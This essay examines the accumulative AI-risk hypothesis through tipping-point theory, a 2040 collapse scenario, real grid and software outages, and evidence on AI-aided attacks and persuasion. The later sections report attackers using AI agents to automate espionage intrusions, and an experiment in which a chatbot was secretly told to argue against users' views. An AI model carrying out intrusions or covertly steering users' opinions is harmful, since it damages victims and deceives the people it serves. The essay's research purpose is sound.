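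Lawrence and colleagues list the spread of AI as one of fourteen stresses on the world's major systems. In this stress they include job losses, cybersecurity threats, misinformation, demand for resources and arms races, so it covers both harm from threat actors and harm driven by incentives. Bales applies to AI the related idea of a polycrisis, in which several crises interact and do more harm than they would separately.

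The main practical lesson of the model is to avoid what Lawrence and colleagues call trigger fixation. During Canada's record wildfire season of 2023, several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires and refused to consider why the fires had become so destructive. Lightning has always started fires, and Lawrence and colleagues argue that some trigger will almost inevitably come along as long as the stresses keep getting worse.

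This is convincing for triggers as common as lightning but less so for rare ones, since a fragile system might go for decades without meeting a large enough shock. The argument also risks being circular. Lawrence and colleagues hold that an event becomes a trigger only because stresses have already eroded the system's resilience, but someone could probably find a stress to blame after any crisis. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure resilience before a crisis. The report suggests they could do this by tracking how much time and money a system needs to recover from shocks, which should increase as it loses resilience.

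### When a collapse needs a trigger

Whether a collapse needs a trigger depends partly on how the system reaches its tipping point, the threshold at which a small further change causes an abrupt and sometimes irreversible shift. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three routes. To picture them, think of the system as a ball in a valley, where a deeper valley means more resilience.

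In noise-induced tipping, a shock throws the ball over the ridge into another valley. In bifurcation tipping, the valley gets shallower until it disappears, and the ball rolls away without a push. In rate-induced tipping, the valley moves sideways faster than the ball can follow, even though it may be as deep as before. A society might, for instance, adapt to the loss of half its office jobs over fifty years but not over five.

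Shocks and declining resilience often work together. As a system becomes less resilient, a smaller shock is enough to make it collapse, and this is the kind of shock Kasirzadeh means by a triggering event. Declining resilience usually needs such a trigger to cause a collapse, but once a system has lost its resilience completely, ordinary day-to-day variation is enough.

Accumulating damage needs no separate trigger. One more addition may push the total past a threshold, or the harm may keep growing without any threshold. Harms that worsen one another may need something to set them off, but once this feedback begins, it can continue without another shock. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that this kind of amplification doesn't require a tipping point either. When a risky event happens repeatedly, the disaster is one of those events turning out badly, and no earlier weakening is necessary.

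Gradual disempowerment can also happen without a trigger, because the permanent loss of human influence would itself be the catastrophe.

### Early warning signals

If resilience declines before a collapse, the decline might be detectable in time. Scheffer and colleagues describe a method based on critical slowing down, the tendency of many systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In the valley picture, the ball takes longer to roll back because the sides are less steep.

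Slow recovery shows up in ordinary data. Suppose a system undoes half of any disturbance within a month, so half carries over to the next. If it loses resilience and undoes only a tenth, nine tenths carry over. Each month then resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation. The fluctuations also get larger, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. Their variance is s²/(1 − a²), where s² is the variance of the monthly shocks and a is the share that carries over. When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the shocks are no bigger.

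The method has worked in a real ecosystem. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 papers that applied such signals to real data. About 68 per cent reported success, 3.4 per cent reported failure, and the rest had mixed or inconclusive results. They warn against taking these figures at face value, because most of the studies looked for signals after researchers already knew that a tipping point had occurred, and because journals are less likely to publish negative results. None of the social science papers reported a failure. Given how difficult societies are to measure, that is more likely to reflect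 which studies people publish than how well the method works.

The warning signals can also be false alarms. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of a simple model of an Atlantic Ocean current. One version had a tipping point, and in the other the current changed smoothly and reversibly. The signals rose significantly in both. Even when a tipping point exists, the signals don't show how far away it is.

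Changes in data collection can produce similar patterns. Rietkerk and colleagues show that variance can rise just because a record contains more observations in later years. This would be a serious problem for public databases of AI harms, where a rising and more erratic incident count might mean that society is becoming less stable, or only that more people are reporting incidents.

A collapse can also come without warning, because a large enough shock can tip a system that shows no sign of slowing down. Rietkerk and colleagues hold that early warning signals cannot anticipate tipping caused by rapid change (rate-induced tipping), while Dakos and colleagues think they sometimes could. Connected systems can also tip one another in a cascade. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) found that the signals can become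 less reliable when a cascade accelerates, because past trends are then a poor guide to what comes next.

Repeated recovery can also be misleading. Before the 1980s, scientists thought Caribbean coral reefs were highly resilient because they had recovered from repeated devastating storms. Then a disease killed the reefs' sea urchins, and the reefs collapsed across a large area. Scheffer and colleagues explain that in a closely connected system, neighbouring parts can help repair local damage while the whole system approaches a threshold. A society that has coped with many cyberattacks may therefore be less secure than its record suggests.

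The tipping point may not exist at all. Rietkerk and colleagues observe that simple climate models, which often isolate a positive feedback to study it, produce tipping points much more readily than detailed models do. Other processes in the detailed models may counteract the feedback, though the detailed models could also be too stable. The same doubt applies to simple models of social collapse. Societies have many negative feedbacks, including elections, insurance and emergency aid, and leaving them out makes collapse look more likely.

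Past warnings about society give further reason for caution. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) cites Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that overpopulation would cause famines, as well as later warnings about peak oil. The predicted catastrophes did not occur, and the public came to trust such warnings less. A false alarm about AI could therefore make people slower to respond to a real one.

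Researchers are most likely to find a threshold when they can watch many similar systems cross it, as they can with lakes, fields or human bodies. Kloor (2009), in *Just Before Collapse*, quotes this point from an early review of warning signals. There is only one global civilisation, so nobody can learn its threshold from repeated collapses. Scheffer and colleagues recommend using the signals to rank systems from fragile to resilient instead of predicting when one will fail. Researchers could, for example, compare how quickly hospitals in different countries recover from similar cyberattacks, even without knowing where the tipping point lies.

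## Gradual collapse with attackers: Kasirzadeh's scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". A perfect storm is a rare coincidence of problems that people could manage separately. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, these five harms have built up by 2040, and a cyberattack then triggers a collapse.

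### The world in 2040

By then nearly everyone relies on a personal AI assistant, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet. Propagandists use AI to fake videos and to write messages that exploit each reader's prejudices, until rational public debate is almost impossible. Kasirzadeh supposes that anyone who has been manipulated once becomes easier to manipulate again. Unlike a leaflet, an AI assistant can also keep trying to influence its user day after day and adjust to the user's reactions.

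Criminals break into household devices and steal people's identities. They also link hijacked devices into networks called botnets, which flood power grids and communication systems with traffic. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier and more infectious germs. Forgeries become so good that people can't be sure an official record or even a message from a friend is real.

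In Kasirzadeh's scenario, mass surveillance spreads through democracies as well as dictatorships. She points to real precedents, including a phone-hacking campaign against Greek opposition politicians and Poland's use of the spyware Pegasus against activists. In 2040, people in the scenario censor themselves because somebody might be watching.

In the story's economy, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones appear because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. The richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Both figures are assumptions of the story, not forecasts or estimates derived from data. A universal basic income falls short, partly because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, which fight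 each other with automated sanctions and digital blockades. Trading programs react to one another so fast that they magnify every swing in the markets.

Finally, constant data collection makes privacy breaches routine, and biased systems single out some groups for unjustified scrutiny. Much of this overlaps with surveillance, and self-censorship appears under both headings, so the five harms are not independent causes.

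### From blackout to war

The collapse begins with a coordinated, AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Kasirzadeh doesn't say who launches it or why. Billions of people lose electricity and essential services, and the blackouts cause economic crashes. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI-driven manipulation, collapse under the strain, and protests and riots follow.

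By now, years of fabricated news have taught people to distrust one another and the authorities, so they are suspicious of attempts to restore order. As markets swing and governments hurriedly rewrite rules, minor errors in AI systems get worse and spread to hospitals and communication networks. Each government is too busy with its own emergency to help organise a global response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars as states or armed groups attack out of desperation or opportunism.

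The early steps in the scenario are easier to believe than the later ones. A long blackout would certainly damage an economy, and people who distrust official announcements would probably be harder to help. The step from failed coordination to widening wars depends much more on what particular leaders decide, and a government whose hospitals have no power might have good reasons to avoid war.

### Which harms need attackers

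The removal test, which takes out everyone who means harm, gives different results for different parts of the story.

| Part of the scenario | What remains without attackers | Does it need attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Recommendation systems that spread falsehoods because falsehoods hold attention | Partly |
| Insecurity | Badly protected devices that nobody exploits | Yes |
| Surveillance and loss of trust | Cameras, data collection and self-censorship | Partly |
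| Economic destabilisation | Job losses, concentrated wealth and unstable markets | Mostly no |
| Rights infringement | Privacy breaches and biased profiling | Mostly no |
| Attack on power grids | Accidental blackouts | Yes, unless an accident can replace it |
| Final wars | Disputes that nobody tries to settle by force | Yes |

Even where attackers are necessary, they may not be sufficient. Criminals can hijack a refrigerator only because a firm sold it without proper protection, probably to save money. The firm meant no harm, so it would remain in a version of the scenario without attackers, but there its carelessness would not cause this kind of damage. Better products and fewer criminals would both reduce the harm.

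If governments count as threat actors, the test removes their surveillance of opponents and critics, but surveillance through ordinary policing and commercial data collection continues. People would still censor themselves to some extent because they react to the possibility of being watched. Kasirzadeh also describes a loop in which citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. A government that began by looking for criminals could come to target its critics.

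Job losses don't require a threat actor. Firms automate because it is cheaper, and they oppose new taxes because they want to keep the money. In the economic warfare between the two blocs, however, the states that impose a blockade are threat actors, because a blockade works by hurting the other side.

The harms that best survive the test play the smallest part in the collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, cyber insecurity lets the attack happen and manufactured distrust obstructs the recovery, but she says much less about how lost jobs or rights violations make the collapse worse. Mass unemployment might plausibly make riots more likely and leave governments with less money for repairs, but the scenario would have to include these effects before unemployment could count as a cause of the collapse. As written, the scenario depends on attackers more than a count of the five harms suggests.

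### Could an accident replace the cyberattack?

Two recent outages involved no attacker. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in more than twenty years. The immediate cause was excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Generators disconnect when the voltage at their connection gets too high. Many of those that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that affects voltage. Losing them raised the voltage further, which made more generators disconnect in a positive feedback loop.

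The cascade began with three large disconnections that removed about 2,000 megawatts of generation, equal to about 8 per cent of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain eventually lost, according to Digital Substation. The power lines to France and Morocco disconnected only 24 seconds after the first of the three. Automatic defences cut off some customers to save the rest, but this could not stop a cascade caused by too much voltage.

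ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed higher voltages than Portugal did, which left little margin before generators disconnected. Many renewable plants could not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional ones gave less support than the rules required. Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and did not have time. The measures they had just used to calm oscillations in the grid also raised the voltage. The association's president, Damian Cortinas, described the result to Euronews (2026) as "a perfect storm of multiple factors". A Spanish government report had already blamed technical and planning errors (Global News, *Spain's April blackout was not due to cyberattack, new report shows*, 2025).

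The blackout spread only to a small area of southern France, which lost power very briefly, and the rest of the European system was not disturbed. Recovery was also quick. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, restarted its first substation ten minutes after the collapse with electricity from France, and it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by seven the next morning (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

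A failure of this kind spreads along power lines, so it would be unlikely to black out three continents at once. That would require something distant grids have in common, such as the same software. The other outage shows how this might work. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose software protects computers from attackers, sent a routine update to computers running Windows. The update supplied 21 fields of data to a program that expected 20, which caused an invalid memory read and crashed the computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), earlier updates of the same type had worked as expected, and an attacker could not have exploited the bug.

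CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices. Microsoft estimates in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that this was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Television stations went off the air, hospitals cancelled appointments and air travel was disrupted across several countries. Many customers were back online within hours, and about 99 per cent of the affected software was running again ten days later.

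Neither outage matches Kasirzadeh's trigger. The blackout cut power to whole countries but stayed in one region, while the faulty update affected organisations around the world without causing a blackout. A bad update to software shared by many grid operators could in principle cut power across many regions, but it would probably still be easier to survive than an attack of the same size. Attackers can choose the most damaging targets and the worst moment, and they can sabotage the repairs, whereas CrowdStrike wanted its faulty update fixed as soon as possible.

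An accident would suit the accumulative hypothesis better, because the hypothesis requires a trigger that a healthy society would survive. Simultaneous blackouts across three continents might devastate even a healthy society. The Iberian blackout was closer to the right size, since Spain and Portugal got through it in under a day. If a similar accident brought down a weakened society in the scenario, the effect of the weakening would be much clearer.

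Even if an accident replaces the cyberattack, the scenario still involves some attackers, because people decide to start the wars at the end. Without those wars, the scenario ends in a deep and possibly worldwide crisis, and it is unclear whether the survivors could recover.

### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that a societal breakdown is not an existential catastrophe, since past civilisations have collapsed without humanity going extinct or suffering a loss it could never recover from. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life nearly everywhere. A collapse in one sector or region could therefore have rapid global effects, unlike earlier collapses.

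This reply gives a good reason to think a collapse could spread more widely than Rome's did, but no reason to think it would be permanent. COVID-19 is an awkward example for her because its disruption spread around the world and then mostly receded. Connections can also speed up recovery. Spain restarted its grid with French electricity, and Microsoft worked with its competitors Google and Amazon to help customers after the CrowdStrike outage.

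Kasirzadeh could have developed that last point further. When one country fails, others can send power, food and engineers. If every region failed at once, there would be nobody outside the disaster to help, and rival blocs might be reluctant to share what they had left. This difference from past collapses makes a slow recovery more likely, but it does not make recovery impossible.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a claim of permanent collapse must explain why recovery would remain impossible. Evidence of a long disruption, or of a society's failure to recover by a particular date, isn't enough. Recovery doesn't require restoring today's institutions or technologies, only that people regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. Two disasters that kill the same number of people could therefore lead to very different futures if only one also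 destroyed the knowledge needed to rebuild.

Luisa Rodriguez, who has done the most detailed work on what would follow a collapse, is less pessimistic than Kasirzadeh. In a study for the Forethought Foundation, she considered whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She thinks this is exceedingly unlikely if half the world's population dies and the infrastructure survives, and still very unlikely if 90 per cent die in something like a nuclear war that also damages infrastructure and cools the climate. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

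One reason is what she calls the grace period. Food stocks and other leftover supplies could keep some survivors alive for perhaps a year to a decade, long enough to learn to farm or fish. Another is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose that 8 million people are left in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

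0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. The assumption of independence matters a great deal here, as Rodriguez acknowledges. With the same 8 million people in eight groups of a million, the chance that all die out would be about 92 per cent, though it is hard to see why a group that large would face such poor odds.

Kasirzadeh replies that modern connections would carry a failure around the world, but a collapse would also cut many of those connections. A drought or an epidemic that struck one group of survivors would then be less likely to reach the others. The connections that make a global collapse more likely are therefore weak evidence about what would happen afterwards, and may even be misleading.

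Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and many of her estimates are personal judgements. Some people she consulted were more pessimistic about whether modern systems would withstand a large shock, because they see these systems as efficient but fragile. Survivors might also fail to rebuild. In a separate post on recovery, Rodriguez says extreme, long-lasting climate change is probably the biggest reason humanity might stagnate for millennia, since farming could become much harder than it was for the first farmers. Another reason would be the exhaustion of coal and oil, which Bostrom worries about. In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, Haydn Belfield says his book chapter on the subject concludes that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely.

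Kasirzadeh's story contains no obvious obstacle of this kind. If its wars were nuclear, they might cool the climate, but Rodriguez expects that effect to last a decade at most. Surveillance seems more likely to be a permanent obstacle, since a government that could watch everyone might be very hard to remove. But the story ends with the power grid down, so most of the cameras would stop working.

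At the end of the scenario, Kasirzadeh writes that recovery would be "extremely challenging" and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility, but her hypothesis requires a collapse that is unrecoverable. The scenario therefore illustrates a global catastrophe better than an existential one. Elsewhere she allows for a weaker reading of her view, as an account of accumulative catastrophic risk. That reading would still justify most of her recommendations, because a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would be well worth preventing even if humanity recovered in a few centuries.

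### Is the model too complex to use?

The second objection Kasirzadeh considers is practical. If many small disruptions interact over many years, tracking them may be impossible, and a model that can't be used to predict anything is of little help in reducing risk. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the world is complicated and researchers can use a model that reflects this to work out which interactions and thresholds to monitor. The paperclip maximiser is simple and elegant, but in her view it leaves out how AI affects societies. She also suggests using computer simulations to study how the harms might interact.

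Kasirzadeh is right that a simple model can be wrong, but a realistic one can still be useless. If any mixture of harms, in any order, could end in collapse, almost no run of events would count against the hypothesis. She leaves open how to identify a critical threshold, map the causes and quantify the combined risk, which are most of what a user of the model would want to know. A simulation would help only if its assumptions came from evidence, because a programmer can make a simulated society collapse or survive by changing how strongly its parts affect one another.

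The story's length also makes it less likely. If it had six links and each had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 26 per cent chance. The hypothesis shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, since there may be many other routes to the same end, but the story's vividness shouldn't be treated as evidence. Researchers could learn more by testing the links one at a time, for instance by comparing how quickly towns with high and low trust in officials return to normal after a blackout. Finding no difference would remove one of the main links between the manipulation and the collapse.

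### How other writers have used the distinction

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh used Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk to criticize an argument about how humanity might survive AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had assumed that powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and listed four ways humanity might survive: technical limits keep AI from becoming powerful enough, people ban it, its goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Vredenburgh objects that their model treats the danger as decisive. If progress stopped at a technical limit, there would be no superintelligence to take over, but an accumulative catastrophe would still be possible because banks, ministries and armies could go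 on installing existing systems.

Kasirzadeh's model case is a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank creates. In her account, decades of deregulation let banks hold less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Small failures that might have led to stricter rules therefore didn't look serious until reserves had fallen so low that a shock could bring down the system. This is a cleaner example of accumulation without attackers than anything in the MISTER scenario, since the banks wanted profit, not a crash. Both examples share a weakness, because economies recover from financial crises.

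The example also bears on a political argument from Cappelen and colleagues, who think a serious accident might persuade the public to support a ban on AI. Vredenburgh finds this convincing for decisive risks but less so for some accumulative ones, because a system that absorbs every shock until it reaches its tipping point produces no early accident to learn from. She prefers something like the stress tests that central banks use to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock.

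Vredenburgh also doubts that the precautionary principle would help much. Roughly, it forbids policies that carry a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. But installing one more AI system adds very little risk and may do a lot of good, so the principle would allow each one in turn, even though it might forbid all the installations taken together. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the systems individually or together, and politicians with short time horizons are likely to judge them individually.

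Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include slow risks because it covers very long periods. If fairly weak AI caused extinction over hundreds of years, they would say that humanity had never reached a technical plateau in their sense. This keeps the model consistent, but it means nobody could tell from the state of the technology whether the plateau had arrived, because that would depend on how societies used the technology for centuries afterwards. They accept Vredenburgh's point about precaution as a matter of politics, but think an ideal decision-maker would still impose a ban at some stage, partly because each year of use makes AI harder to give up and so raises the risk in later years.

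Other writers have taken up the accumulative idea but mostly left out the attackers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and lists the erosion of knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, value lock-in and human enfeeblement as accumulative. It covers cyberattacks and biological weapons in a separate chapter on misuse. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) connects Kasirzadeh's hypothesis with falling shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI, and argues that these could feed polarisation and eventually lead to a catastrophe. Unlike these economic harms, Kasirzadeh's own scenario requires threat actors, so its plausibility depends much more on how much AI helps people who attack and deceive others.

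## Evidence on AI-aided attacks and manipulation

By 2026 criminals, spies and propagandists were all using AI. In Kasirzadeh's account, attackers trigger the collapse and spread much of the distrust that hinders recovery. Evidence that attackers use AI doesn't support this account by itself, because it depends on harm compounding, so that each attack leaves society less able to cope with the next.

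If a country suffers 100 attacks one year, at a cost of £1 million each, and 200 the next, losses of £200 million in the second year would be in proportion to the number of attacks. Losses of £400 million would mean that either the attacks or the country had changed. Compounding would show up as higher losses from attacks of similar strength, longer recovery times, failures that spread more often from one sector to another, and falling trust in genuine warnings. The comparison of losses only works for attacks of similar strength, because losses per attack also rise when criminals choose richer victims.

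### Attacks run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented case. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking in, according to SecureWorld (2025). They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, reported that the attackers got into only a small number of their targets.

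The labour the spies saved mattered more than what they obtained. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In most of the operations, AI agents carried out or directed the intrusion, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Bostrom's point about access applies here, since more of the people who want to do damage are becoming able to do it. So far they have mostly used this ability for spying, theft and extortion.

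Some of these cases also show how harm spreads from one victim to others. One criminal broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Others in the same loose collective caused a small cascade by stealing victims' access keys to AI services and using one of the keys for about three weeks to attack more organisations, including a French retail chain.

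Such cases cannot show whether cascades are becoming more common, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and can observe only the use of its own models. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that number depends on how hard the company looked as well as on how much misuse there was.

AI also makes mistakes when attackers use it. In May 2026, Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The criminals planned to use the attack on a large scale, but their errors probably hindered them, and the software's maker issued a fix (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

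The September cases include biological research. Anthropic said it had blocked work that could have led to biological weapons and had strengthened the safeguards in its latest models, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. This is a company's account of its own customers, not an official assessment, and it doesn't establish whether anyone Anthropic stopped could have succeeded. The main fear is a single devastating release, which would be more a decisive risk than an accumulative one.

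### More flaws found and more flaws fixed

Most of the available numbers concern vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use to break in. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November. This was over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

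If the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit held at 1.4 per cent while the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws more than doubled too. But a newly recorded flaw may have been in the software for years, and finding it makes the software safer if somebody fixes it before an attacker uses it. VulnCheck found in July that attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the flaws discovered by AI. One of its researchers thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

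Much published attack code is also worthless. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) explains that VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject repositories for containing no attack code, and that AI-written fakes are now common.

Google's count of exploited flaws is much smaller than VulnCheck's, but it is also rising. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as cited by Greig (2026), reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace the year would end with about 212, two thirds more than in 2025. Google's count of flaws exploited before the software's makers knew about them had shown no such trend, at 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025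 (Paganini, 2026).

Google attributes the 2026 increase mainly to attackers exploiting dangerous flaws faster, and suggests they may find it easier to use AI to exploit published flaws than to discover new ones. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication. By the seventh day, five more groups were exploiting it. Publishing a flaw lets customers protect themselves but also alerts attackers to it, so faster discovery can leave customers worse off if they are slow to respond.

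British officials are more cautious about whether attacks have increased. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google, which counts each exploited flaw once, regardless of the number of victims. Neither source measures the damage the attacks did.

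Defenders have also gained a great deal from AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). AI can also rule out whole classes of flaw in advance. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Before AI, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. But a proof covers only the property it states. One of the new proofs, for example, rules out memory errors in certain test programs for inputs up to a set size, but it would not stop an attacker who got a password from an employee.

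AI is helping people find software flaws faster than they fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the others may be recent, or the ledger may be out of date. Even so, the growing backlog of known flaws is one of the few measurable examples of accumulation.

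A patch protects nobody until it is installed. According to Martin, state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a patch. Ordinary cost-cutting creates many of the openings that attackers use. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including companies that keep obsolete systems running to save money.

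The NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but it warns that they will have to invest to realise it. A British pilot that used AI to search government networks found hundreds of potential security problems, and the government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks. The NCSC's argument is more convincing for a large bank than for a small clinic with old software and no security staff. If the two share a supplier, the bank's advantage may not protect it from a failure that begins outside its own systems.

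### One conversation or eight weeks of hints

Two large studies in 2026 tested how far AI can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The paper's four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

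The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters then had about eight more hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much for a children's charity as professional fundraisers did. People who talked to the AI gave an extra 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while those who talked to the fundraisers gave an extra 7 pence.

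AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

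These experiments pay people to have a persuasive conversation, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and voice features, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

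The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by about 21 points.

If manipulation makes people easier to manipulate again, as Kasirzadeh supposes, its effect should grow over time. Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income every week and found no clear sign that the effect grew. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often, but they were no more persuaded.

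But the experiment is better evidence that a chatbot has few chances to persuade than that repetition doesn't work. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 40 per cent still hadn't encountered it. Even the people with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest. That is a narrow range for testing repetition. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received them, the estimated effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, still a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

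A company could tell its chatbot to persuade more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. An obvious case came in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The experiment can't rule out subtler methods, such as training a model to be persuasive or steering it towards biased sources. Its participants also knew they were in a study, and eight weeks is short compared with the years in Kasirzadeh's story.

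Persuasion fades, too. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15 per cent of its original size. Suppose that someone had one such conversation every ten months, and that each had the same effect. The shift just after each conversation would level off at

12.9 / (1 − 0.147) ≈ 15 points

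which is barely more than after the first. More frequent conversations would leave less time for fading, so the danger of gradual manipulation depends heavily on how often people talk at length with a chatbot that wants to change their minds. At present they seldom talk to one about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

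### Fabricated news and trust

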